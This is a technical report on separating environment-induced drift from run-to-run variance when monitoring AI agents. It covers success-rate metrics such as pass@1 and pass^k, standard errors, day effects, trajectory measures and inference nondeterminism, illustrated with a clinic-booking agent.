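# Separating environment-induced drift from run-to-run variance in AI agents

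## What drift means when an agent is already unpredictable

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take steps, call tools and act on the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do clerical work across several computer systems. Operators need to know whether an agent that worked in March still works in June. The tools, websites and databases around an agent change, sometimes without notice, and this can alter what the agent does even if nobody has touched the agent itself. But an agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next when nothing has changed. This makes a drop in its success rate hard to interpret, because the cause could be a changed tool that calls for a repair, or it could be chance, in which case nothing needs fixing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that teams without systematic tests cannot tell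 a real regression, meaning a fall in quality, from noise.

### The parts of an agent, and why fixed weights are not enough

A patient might ask an agent that books clinic appointments for a dermatologist next week, before noon. The model calls the clinic's scheduling API (application programming interface, a way for one program to send requests to another) and gets a list of free slots. It picks one, sends a booking request and tells the patient the time. The *harness* is the software around the model. It consists of the standing instructions, the settings, the memory handling, and the loop that carries tool calls to the API and responses back to the model. The *environment* is everything outside the model and the harness that the agent reads or acts on, which here means the scheduling API, the calendar behind it and the host machines. A *run* is one complete attempt at one request, and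 its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool responses.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, instead defines an agent as its prompt, tools, model and control logic together. Treating the tools as separate from the agent is more useful here, because the clinic's software supplier can change the API and the agent's operator may first hear of it from patients.

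A model's weights, the numbers set by training, turn an input text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The serving software then samples from those probabilities, which is one reason identical requests can end differently. An agent's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same, because after the first tool call its input includes whatever the API returned. If the API used to return a date as 2026-04-03 and now returns 03/04, the same model may read the third of April as the fourth of March and base every later step on that mistake.

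Such changes are ordinary maintenance. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) lists some that don't alter what a tool does, such as renaming parameters, revising descriptions, adding examples or offering the agent more tools. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills (stored procedures that an agent can reuse), warns that even a correctly written, unedited skill can fail when APIs and data formats change.

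A constant version number also doesn't prove that the weights are constant. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, point out that a vendor can update what it serves under a fixed model name. Such an update changes the model, not the environment, but the operator may be unable to tell the difference. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that prompt templates, runtime policies and accumulated memory can also shift behaviour under the same base model. Most of these sit in the harness. An agent can therefore change for reasons unrelated to its environment, so evidence of a change is not enough to identify its cause.

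### A success probability for every task

A simple model separates environment-induced drift from run-to-run variance. Let p_i be the probability that the agent succeeds at task i in a given environment. Each run of task i is then one random draw that succeeds with probability p_i. Nobody can observe p_i directly, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, estimate it by running each task K times and dividing the number of successes by K.

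*Run-to-run variance* is the spread of results over repeated runs of the same task while p_i stays constant. *Drift* is a lasting change in the p_i, or more generally in the probabilities of the agent's outcomes. Drift is *environment-induced* if a change in the environment caused it.

Drift and run-to-run variance are independent. A booking task with a p_i of 0.5 is as variable as a yes-or-no outcome can be, but if p_i is still 0.5 a year later, it has not drifted. An agent whose p_i falls from 0.99 to 0.95 is still steady by most standards, but it has drifted and now fails five times as often. Rabanser and colleagues draw a related distinction between consistency, which they measure under identical conditions, and robustness, which they measure by deliberately disturbing the tools or the environment and comparing success rates before and after.

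Because the definition applies to each task separately, drift can occur without changing the average success rate. Suppose an API update makes new bookings easier and rescheduling harder, so that half the tasks rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and the other half fall from 0.9 to 0.7. Every p_i has changed, but the average is still 0.8. The average can also change without drift. Suppose easy requests succeed with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.5. If the mix shifts from three easy requests for every hard one to equal numbers of each, the overall rate falls from 80% to 70%, although no p_i has changed. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, would count this second case as drift too, because they define drift as any difference between the distributions of the data at two times. The narrower, task-by-task definition is better suited to asking about the agent,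 because a harder mix of patients is not a fault in the agent or its tools.

A recorded rate can also change because the scoring has changed. A stricter scorer lowers the scores without changing any p_i. Zhang and Esposito write each score as the sum of the agent's current reliability, the scorer's strictness and random noise. The reliability term changes from week to week, partly because of deliberate repairs and partly for reasons not given in the firm's records.

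### Standard error and false alarms

If each of n independent runs succeeds with probability p, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate away from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For 100 runs with p = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of batches of 100 runs will have a success rate within two standard errors of 80%, or between roughly 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

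The formula assumes that every run has the same success probability p. If 100 different tasks get one run each, the standard error is at most 4 points, because tasks that always succeed or always fail add no chance variation. If half the tasks have a success probability of 1.0 and half have 0.6, the average is still 80%, but the standard error over that fixed set is 3.5 points.

None of this is specific to agents. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes its formulas largely from the older literature on experiment design, and recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores. The noise is large enough to mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that scores from one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

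A *false alarm* is a signal of change when nothing has changed. Suppose the clinic's operator makes 100 test runs a day, knows that the true success rate is 80%, and investigates whenever fewer than 72 succeed. With no change, that happens on 2% of days, or about seven times a year. Lowering the threshold to 68 brings false alarms below one a year but also makes real declines harder to detect. If the true rate falls to 75%, the operator would investigate on about 21% of days under the original rule and about 4% under the stricter one. Statisticians fix the false-alarm probability they will tolerate before they look at the data and call it the *significance level*; 5% is a common choice.

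### The day effect

Those calculations treat runs as independent, but runs on the same afternoon often are not. For example, if the scheduling API is slow on Monday, all of that day's runs are affected. A temporary shift that affects all runs made at about the same time is a *day effect*, even if it lasts only an hour.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a brief on work for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes this problem in a test of an airborne radar that must locate ships to within 250 metres. The plan calls for six days of measurements spread over a month. Sea state and atmospheric conditions differ from day to day, so errors on the same day resemble each other, and an analyst who ignores this can reach the wrong conclusion about whether the radar meets the requirement.

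A large sample taken on one day can make an estimate of an agent's long-run success rate look more precise than it is. Suppose day effects shift the clinic agent's success rate around a long-run 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. By the formula above, a thousand runs on one day have a standard error of 1.3 points, but that measures only the uncertainty about *that day's* rate. The uncertainty about the long-run rate also includes the day's shift, so it is √(3² + 1.3²), or about 3.3 points. Ten thousand runs on the same day would only reduce it to 3.0, because they still sample only one day's environment. Spreading the original thousand runs evenly over ten days would reduce it to 1.6, provided the days are independent.

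The size of real day effects is much less certain. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for them in a model with no tools. They gave one multiple-choice physics problem to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025 and collected 6,930 answers. The average score was 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no trend over the period that would suggest drift. They estimated that daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.139 between the highest and lowest points.

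That 20% needs some caution. Their test gave each of nearly ninety frequencies a 5% chance of standing out by luck, so pure noise would produce about four peaks on average, and they found six. One peak does support their result, because it lies at 21 hours, where a daily rhythm that varies over the week should produce one. They suspect that providers lower the quality of their service when servers are busy, but they had no locally hosted model for comparison and tested only one problem.

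*Agents of Discovery* (2025), by contrast, reports that average results stayed roughly stable when an agent built on GPT-4.1 was run over five days, including a weekend, although responses came faster at the weekend. Five days are too few to rule out a shift of a few points, and neither result establishes the day effect for an agent with a different model and a live API. The operator of such an agent has to measure the effect in that agent's own environment.

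### Hard cases

Suppose a booking takes four API calls, 5% of calls have always failed at random, and a single failed call ruins the run. If nothing else goes wrong, the success probability is 0.95⁴, or 81%. These failures all come from the environment, but they are still run-to-run variance because the agent has always worked with this failure rate. It would be environment-induced drift if the rate rose to 10% and stayed there, lowering the success probability to 0.90⁴, or 66%.

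How far the success rate falls depends as much on the harness as on the API. If the harness retries each failed call once, and failures are independent, the same deterioration lowers the agent's success rate only from 99% to 96%, so an operator who watches success rates may never notice it.

An outage of one hour is harder to classify. If the clinic agent's 100 daily runs are spread evenly over ten hours, ten of them fail and the day's expected rate drops from 80% to 72%, right at the threshold of the alarm rule above. An alarm would be correct in the sense that something did happen, but the p_i return to their old values when the API comes back, so this is a day effect. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers methods for finding changes in the event logs of business processes, likewise treats a momentary change as an outlier or "blip" and notes that detection methods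 usually aim at permanent changes.

There is no general minimum for how long a change must last to count as drift. Webb and colleagues include a minimum duration for stability in their formal definitions but leave its value open because it differs between fields. The operator has to choose a value, perhaps a week for the clinic, and should do so before looking at the results. If the API goes down for maintenance every Sunday night, that would be "recurring drift" in the process-mining survey's terms. Under the definition used here, the outage is part of the environment's normal behaviour, so the record of normal behaviour has to include Sundays.

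An outage can also cause drift that continues after the environment is back to normal. Suppose the agent keeps a memory between runs and, during the bad hour, stores a note that the booking system is unreliable and patients should telephone. The API recovers, but the note stays and success rates remain low. Richard and colleagues worry about retained state because test evidence goes out of date while the configuration records still show an unchanged system.

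In the last case, the change alters the agent's path but not its result. The API starts requiring a separate call to confirm each slot, and the agent adapts, making five calls instead of four and booking as successfully as before. Whether this is drift depends on what counts as an outcome. If only success and failure count, there is no drift. There is drift if the operator also pays for each call, or has to show an auditor which patient records the agent opened, because the probabilities of those outcomes have changed. Rabanser and colleagues score the path and the use of resources separately from success. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a statistical summary of the trajectory detected 86% of behavioural changes where a pass-or-fail test detected none. The figure comes from three scenarios tested by the method's developer, so it may not carry over, but it does show that a flat success rate does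 not rule out a change in behaviour.

### Two meanings of one word

The literature uses "drift" inconsistently, for both of the things distinguished above. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, use it for differences between outputs when the same model gets the same request again under the same settings. They report that one model with 120 billion parameters gave consistent output in only 12.5% of runs, although nothing had changed between those runs. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, uses both meanings, calling variation among repeats of one prompt "baseline behavioural drift" and progressive change over time "behavioural drift".

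This report uses "run-to-run variance" for variation among repeats under constant conditions, whatever a source calls it, and "drift" only for a lasting change in the probabilities. The distinction matters in practice because a monitor built to detect "drift" in Khatchadourian and Franco's sense would go off every day on a stable agent that words its confirmations differently each time.

Two other uses of "drift" fit neither meaning. In the work on function calling, "interface drift" refers to a change in the tools, which may have no effect on the agent. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses the word for a progressive decline over long sequences of interaction, as context accumulates and groups of agents coordinate less well. His evidence comes from simulation, not deployed systems. If such a decline happens within one long run and a fresh start cures it, it is part of how that run goes, and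 p_i already includes it. If memory carries the decline into later runs, it is drift, and the harness is the first place to look for the cause.

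## Choosing what to measure: pass@1, pass^k and measures of the path taken

An operator looking for drift has to summarize each batch of runs in a few numbers, and will miss any change that doesn't affect those numbers. Most operators start by measuring whether each run succeeded.

*Pass@1* is the probability that one run succeeds, averaged over tasks, so it is the mean of the p_i. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent runs of the same task succeeds, which for a single task is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. *Pass^k*, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed, which for a single task is p_i^k. Both are also averaged over tasks. For a booking task with p_i = 0.8, pass@4 is 0.998 and pass^4 is 0.41. At k = 1, both measures equal pass@1.

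*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. In its tasks, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. The paper argues that pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a good attempt among several, but that a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. *BC-Bench* (2026), a set of programming tasks for business software, omits pass@k because users are not expected to retry a task several times to get a success.

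Pass@k is also a poor measure of drift. If a task's success probability falls from 0.7 to 0.5, pass@8 only falls from 0.9999 to 0.996. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, found that pass@k was similarly insensitive to an improvement. After further training, a Qwen model's pass@1 rose by between 3.9 and 14.5 points in each of five business settings, but the overall difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant. Pass@k does help when a task that used to succeed some of the time now fails in all of twenty runs, because the API may have lost something the task needs.

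### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Suppose the clinic's agent succeeds in c = 8 of n = 10 runs of one task, and the operator wants to know pass^4. Yao and colleagues' method is to consider every group of four runs that one could pick from the ten, and to take the fraction of groups in which all four succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Here C(10, 4) = 210 and C(8, 4) = 70, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or about 0.33. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). In this example it is 1, because with only two failures, every group of four must include a success.

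Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.8⁴ = 0.41, but on average this method overestimates the chance that four runs all succeed. It would be correct if the operator knew that p was exactly 0.8, but 8 out of 10 is only an estimate of p. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the method amounts to drawing the four runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count more than once. If p is 0.8, the method averages 0.47 over many batches of ten runs, while the estimate from groups is *unbiased*, meaning that it averages the true value, 0.41.

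An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. For one task, Milletarì and Kundu give its exact variance as

Σ (r = 1 to k) [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs share exactly r runs. Because the groups overlap, 210 of them contain no more information than the ten runs they are drawn from. With p = 0.8, n = 10 and k = 4, the standard error is 0.28, so an estimate of 0.33 for a single task is nearly useless. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error to 0.028.

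In practice p is unknown, so the operator has to use c/n in its place. This makes the standard error unreliable when c/n is close to 0 or 1. After ten successes in ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but an agent with p = 0.95 would succeed in all ten runs about 60% of the time.

What counts as a run also matters. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the error of counting each test of a single attempt as a separate run in the formula. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.98, although the agent made only one attempt and that attempt failed. The clinic's operator would make the same mistake by checking one booking for the right doctor, day and patient, then counting the checks as three runs.

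### What pass^k adds to pass@1

Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 0.70. The first succeeds with probability 0.7 on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. The second always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.70. The second agent's operator can list the requests that fail and send them to a receptionist, but the first agent's operator can't, because any request might fail. Pass^k has to be computed for each task and then averaged, because pooling all the runs and raising the overall success rate to the eighth power would give about 0.06 for both agents.

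Real agents differ in this way too. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting support. An agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through tools, and a program compares the resulting database with the correct one. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. These are the six with the highest pass@1:

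| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | pass^20 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 47.5% | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 25.2% | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 16.2% | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 20.1% | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 45.6% | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 13.4% | 31 |

The pass^20 column gives the unbiased estimate, which with 20 runs is the share of tasks solved every time. Li and colleagues publish higher figures for most models (30.6% for GPT-5.4, for example) because they use the shortcut (c/n)^20, where c is the number of successes in n runs. Under this formula, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores 0.36 instead of zero. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes models on difficult tasks.

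GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Its results varied from run to run on only 129 tasks, compared with 334 for GPT-5.4. Only tasks with varying results add noise, so an operator using this benchmark as a fixed test set for drift would see less noise with GPT-6 Astra and could detect a change of a given size sooner.

The published standard error for Claude Opus 5's pass@1 is 1.9 points, but most of that is uncertainty about how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu point out that if the question is only about these particular tasks, only run-to-run variation remains. With 10,140 runs, that variation contributes at most half a point. An operator who compares results on the same test set in March and June needs the smaller figure, plus an allowance for day effects.

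The size of pass^k also depends on when the runs take place. Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.9 on good days and 0.5 on bad ones, and the two are equally common. A single run on a random day succeeds with probability 0.7. Four runs all succeed with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, if they are on separate days, and (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2, or 0.36, if they are on the same day. An operator who ran the baseline over four days and the later check in one afternoon could therefore see pass^4 rise by 12 points with no drift. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared conditions can only raise pass^k above p^k, and recommends treating a large gap as a warning that the runs are not independent. The comparison has to be made within one task, because differences between tasks produce the same gap. The second agent above, for example, has a pass^8 of 0.70 with no shared conditions.

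### Is pass^k a more sensitive alarm?

When all tasks have the same success probability p and the runs are independent, pass^k is no better than pass@1 at detecting drift, even though it falls more steeply when an agent gets worse. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.92, pass@1 drops by 3 points, while pass^8 drops from 0.66 to 0.51, about five times as much. But the standard error of pass^8 is also between five and six times as large. The total number of successes contains all the information in the runs about p, so no other summary of the same runs can do better.

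When tasks have different success rates, pass^k gives them different weights. If p is a task's success rate, the slope of p^k is k·p^(k−1). For k = 8, a one-point fall in p lowers the task's contribution by about 7.5 points if p was 0.99, but by only 0.06 points if p was 0.5. Pass^8 therefore mostly measures changes in tasks that used to be reliable.

The following calculations assume 100 tasks, each run eight times before a change and eight times after. Each entry is the expected fall divided by the standard error of the difference between before and after, so a larger number means the change is easier to detect.

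| Change | pass@1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks fall from 0.95 to 0.92 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Half the tasks fall from 0.99 to 0.94, the others stay at 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Half the tasks fall from 0.5 to 0.4, the others stay at 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

In the second row pass^8 is far better, because the erratic tasks add a lot of noise to pass@1 and almost none to pass^8. In the third row pass^8 cannot detect the change. The operator can get the same benefit in the second row by computing pass@1 separately for the reliable tasks, which also gives 3.9. The other half of the tasks can still be used to detect the change in the third row.

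However, the operator should use separate runs to select the reliable tasks, not the baseline runs that go into the comparison. A task with p = 0.9 succeeds eight times out of eight 43% of the time. A group selected for perfect records will include such tasks, and their success rate will seem to fall from 100% to 90% in the next round even though nothing has changed.

The calculations for pass^8 used n = k, which requires the fewest runs but discards the most information. With eight runs and k = 8, each task scores 1 if all eight succeed and 0 otherwise. A task that drops from seven successes to none therefore shows no change, while one that drops from eight to seven falls from 1 to 0. *BC-Bench* has the same limitation because it measures consistency with pass^5 over five runs per task, though it partly makes up for this by also reporting the average success rate.

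In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents that operated a desktop computer three times on each task. They tested for changes in both the number of tasks solved every time and the number of successes per task. When they made the instructions clearer, Kimi 2.5's successes per task rose significantly, but the number of tasks it solved every time did not. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of tasks solved every time rose significantly, but successes per task did not. This fits the weighting described above, because Claude started with a pass@1 of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for Kimi, and so had more tasks that were close to being solved every time.

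They also made cosmetic changes to the environment that did not affect how anything worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass@1 fell from 0.702 to 0.675 and its pass^3 from 0.612 to 0.557. The drop in pass^3 was twice as large, but both tests detected the change, so the larger drop gave no advantage in detection. GPT-5's decline was smaller and not significant, and Kimi 2.5's scores hardly changed. One of the three runs in the altered condition came from the original environment, which probably made the effects look smaller than they were.

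The best reason to use pass^k is that the user needs repeated success. A patient booking eight weekly treatments needs eight correct bookings, and pass^8 approximates the probability of getting them all. Most patients book only once, so pass@1 describes their experience better.

### Measures that can move while success stays flat

An agent's environment can change considerably without the agent failing more often. Rabanser and colleagues injected API, login and tool-calling faults with a probability of 20%, and in a separate test altered the names and data formats in the tools' interfaces. Most of their 15 models kept nearly all of their original success rate in both tests. They caution that they tested only some of the disturbances an agent might meet, and the cosmetic changes that affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a desktop show that agents are not always this resilient. But where an agent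 copes this well, its success rate is a poor measure of changes in its environment, and its trajectory may be a better one.

Rabanser and colleagues define several ways to compare the trajectories of two runs. For the mix of actions, they calculate the share of calls that went to each type of action in each run, then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two mixes, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. For the order of actions, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. If the clinic's agent used to search, book and confirm, and now searches twice before booking and confirming, the distance is one insertion divided by four actions, or 0.25. For cost, time and number of calls, they use the standard deviation divided by the mean.

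They designed these measures to gauge consistency. To look for drift, an operator would check whether later runs differ from baseline runs more than the baseline runs differ from one another. They also found that agents picked similar types of action from run to run but performed them in varying order. Order is therefore noisier in an unchanged agent, so the mix of tool calls is the better measure to start with.

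A consistency score should not be used to measure drift, because it can rise when an agent gets worse. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of a task's outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 0 when p = 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. If an API change makes a task that used to succeed half the time fail every time, its consistency rises from 0 to 1.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measure the entropy of an agent's recent tool calls, which is low when the agent keeps calling one tool and high when it spreads its calls over many. They treat high and sharply rising entropy over five steps as a sign that the agent has lost its way. This measure can miss drift because it ignores which tools the agent uses. If an agent replaces every call to an old search tool with a call to a new one, the entropy stays the same even though the frequencies of those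 tools change. High entropy is also not always a fault. The strongest of their ten models had the most of these episodes, in up to 19% of runs, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to more ambitious strategies.

Their *partial credit*, which divides a task into weighted parts, is more useful for long tasks. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query earns 0.25, fixing it earns 0.35, and preserving the data and passing the tests earn 0.20 each. If the agent already fails a task every time, its success rate cannot fall, but its partial credit still can, and the part that stopped working suggests where to look.

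Error messages are the most direct evidence of trouble with a tool, but they are also common when the environment hasn't changed. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 made 10.4 tool calls per run and got 1.7 errors, or about one error for every six calls. Fewer errors don't mean better work. MiniMax-M2.5 had only 1.0 per run, but it also made half as many calls and solved almost nothing. A better measure is the number of errors per call, tracked separately for each tool and error code and compared with the baseline.

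The absence of errors is weak evidence of success. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them the agent finished normally after making at least one call that changes records, and in 67% the last tool response also contained no explicit error, but the database was still wrong. A change of date format at the clinic can also cause a failure without an error, which only a check of the calendar will show.

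Cost can change even when the agent takes exactly the same steps. In Thinkingbox, the model processes the tool descriptions and the history so far on every turn. Claude Opus 5 processed an average of 25,000 to 41,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, depending on the type of task. If a supplier doubles the length of the tool descriptions, every turn costs more.

Refusals should be counted separately from other failures, because declining to book a patient and booking the wrong one are both failures but need different fixes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends also recording how often the agent attempts prohibited actions and how often the controls block them. A rise in blocked attempts may mean that a tool now offers actions it didn't offer before.

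The following pairings are plausible starting points for the clinic. They are based on how such an agent works rather than on an experiment, so the operator would have to test them.

| Change in the environment | Measure most likely to move | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| The API times out more often | Timeouts per call, retries, duration | Small if the harness retries |
| The API renames a parameter | Rejected calls per tool | None if the agent reads the error and corrects the call |
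| Booking requires an extra confirmation | Calls per run, mix of calls | None if the agent adapts |
| Responses or tool descriptions get longer | Tokens and cost per run | None at first |
| The supplier adds a second search tool | Mix of calls | Either direction |
| A response carries a new privacy warning | Refusals, transfers to staff | Falls |
| Dates change format without an error | Wrong values in the calendar | Falls |

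Bhardwaj argues for testing many features of a trajectory at once, because a pass-or-fail result discards most of the information in a run. But a change in the path is only a reason to investigate further, since the agent may simply have adapted.

### Fixing the main measure in advance

With so many measures, one of them will often seem to have changed. If an operator tests ten independent measures at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Path measures overlap (more calls usually mean more tokens), which lowers the probability, but it stays well above 5%. Choosing the measure after seeing the data has the same effect as testing all ten, even if the operator reports only one.

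The remedy is to choose one main measure, and the size of change that would call for action, before the runs begin. Hsu and colleagues similarly propose that banks set minimum acceptable results in advance and avoid combining the measures into one score. Rabanser and colleagues do average several of their measures into an overall score, though they advise readers to examine the individual measures that matter for their own use. An average is risky for detecting drift because more regular costs could offset a fall in success.

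For most operators, the main measure should be pass@1 on a fixed test set. It matches the experience of a user who asks once, its standard error is simple to compute, and it responds to changes in hard tasks as well as easy ones. Success should depend on the final state of the records, not on the agent's report. Operators should also check the answer key, since an error in it can hold a task's success rate so close to zero that it can't fall much further. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

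The record of each failed run should include the cause of the failure. Thinkingbox counts API errors and crashes of the test system as failures, which is reasonable for comparing models, but an operator looking for drift needs to distinguish a broken test system from a broken booking tool.

With pass@1 as the main measure, the path measures can help explain a fall in it, or justify extra runs when it is flat. If a path measure also needs to raise alarms on its own, the operator can split the permitted false-alarm rate, for example 4% for pass@1 and 1% for errors per call. The clinic may prefer a different main measure if another outcome matters more, such as calls per completed booking if it pays for each call, or records opened per run if it faces audits.

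## Measuring how much an unchanged agent varies

An operator can't call a fall in pass@1 unusual without knowing how much pass@1 varies when nothing has changed. This variation comes from the model, the computers that serve it, the tools, the host machines and the *judge* (the model or person that scores the agent's output). Better settings can remove a little of it, but the operator can only measure the rest and average it out.

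### How one token changes the outcome of a run

A language model writes its output one token at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting the operator can often choose. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

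At temperature 0, the same request should always produce the same text, but often it doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight as New York City.

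The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Every score a model computes depends on many such additions.

The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is. A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the GPU software divides up the work differently for batches of different sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two processors add the numbers a, b, c and d. With one request, each processor adds two of the numbers and the software combines the results, as (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor has enough work to take whole requests, so it adds the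 four numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums can differ in their last digits.

The number of other requests a server is handling can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the model's output. The output looks random to a user only because the user can't see the server's load. Different hardware or a new version of the GPU software can also change the order of the additions. People often attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

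A difference in the last digits matters only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But one different token can change the rest of the run, because each token the model chooses depends on the ones before it. Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in two runs at temperature 0, in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were the same, then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first tool call searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Both runs reached the right file, but the run with the narrow search put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The run with the broad search looked at more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

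### Ten rounds each of twelve configurations

That pair comes from a collection of 60,000 trajectories. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source programs, with automated tests that check whether the agent fixed each one. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training in programming, and Devstral-2) with two harnesses. They ran each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers suggest. Each of the resulting 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times.

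Each configuration was run for ten rounds, where a *round* is one run of every task. A configuration's best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between rounds was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The researchers used these figures to calculate how many rounds a comparison needs. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% in the simpler harness, but single rounds ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who tested an "old" and a "new" version once each could have reported an improvement of 3.6 points without changing anything.

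Independent runs would produce about as much spread as the 1.5 points observed. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%. If every task had that success probability, the standard deviation between rounds would be 2.1 points, but it should be smaller because some tasks always succeed and others never do. Using the published pass@5 and pass^5 to estimate how much difficulty varies between tasks lowers the expected figure to about 1.4. This configuration therefore shows no clear sign of a day effect or any other extra source of variation. There were few ways for one to arise, because the model ran on the researchers' own servers and the tasks don't depend on a live booking service that other people are using. An agent that depends on such a service could vary more.

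At temperature 0, the standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six model-harness pairs and rose in the other four. With ten rounds per configuration, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, and none of the four increases is statistically significant alone. The results suggest that temperature 0 did not reduce the variance, but they are too uncertain to show an increase.

Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56, and for Qwen3-32B from token 9 to token 32. Trajectories run to thousands of tokens, so the difference still had nearly the whole run to grow. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 from 31.4% to 20.4%. If an operator tests at temperature 0 but serves patients at another temperature, the baseline doesn't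 describe the agent those patients use.

### Repeatable inference and its limits

The provider of a model can remove the rounding effect with *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software is slower because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, an open-source serving program, and recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

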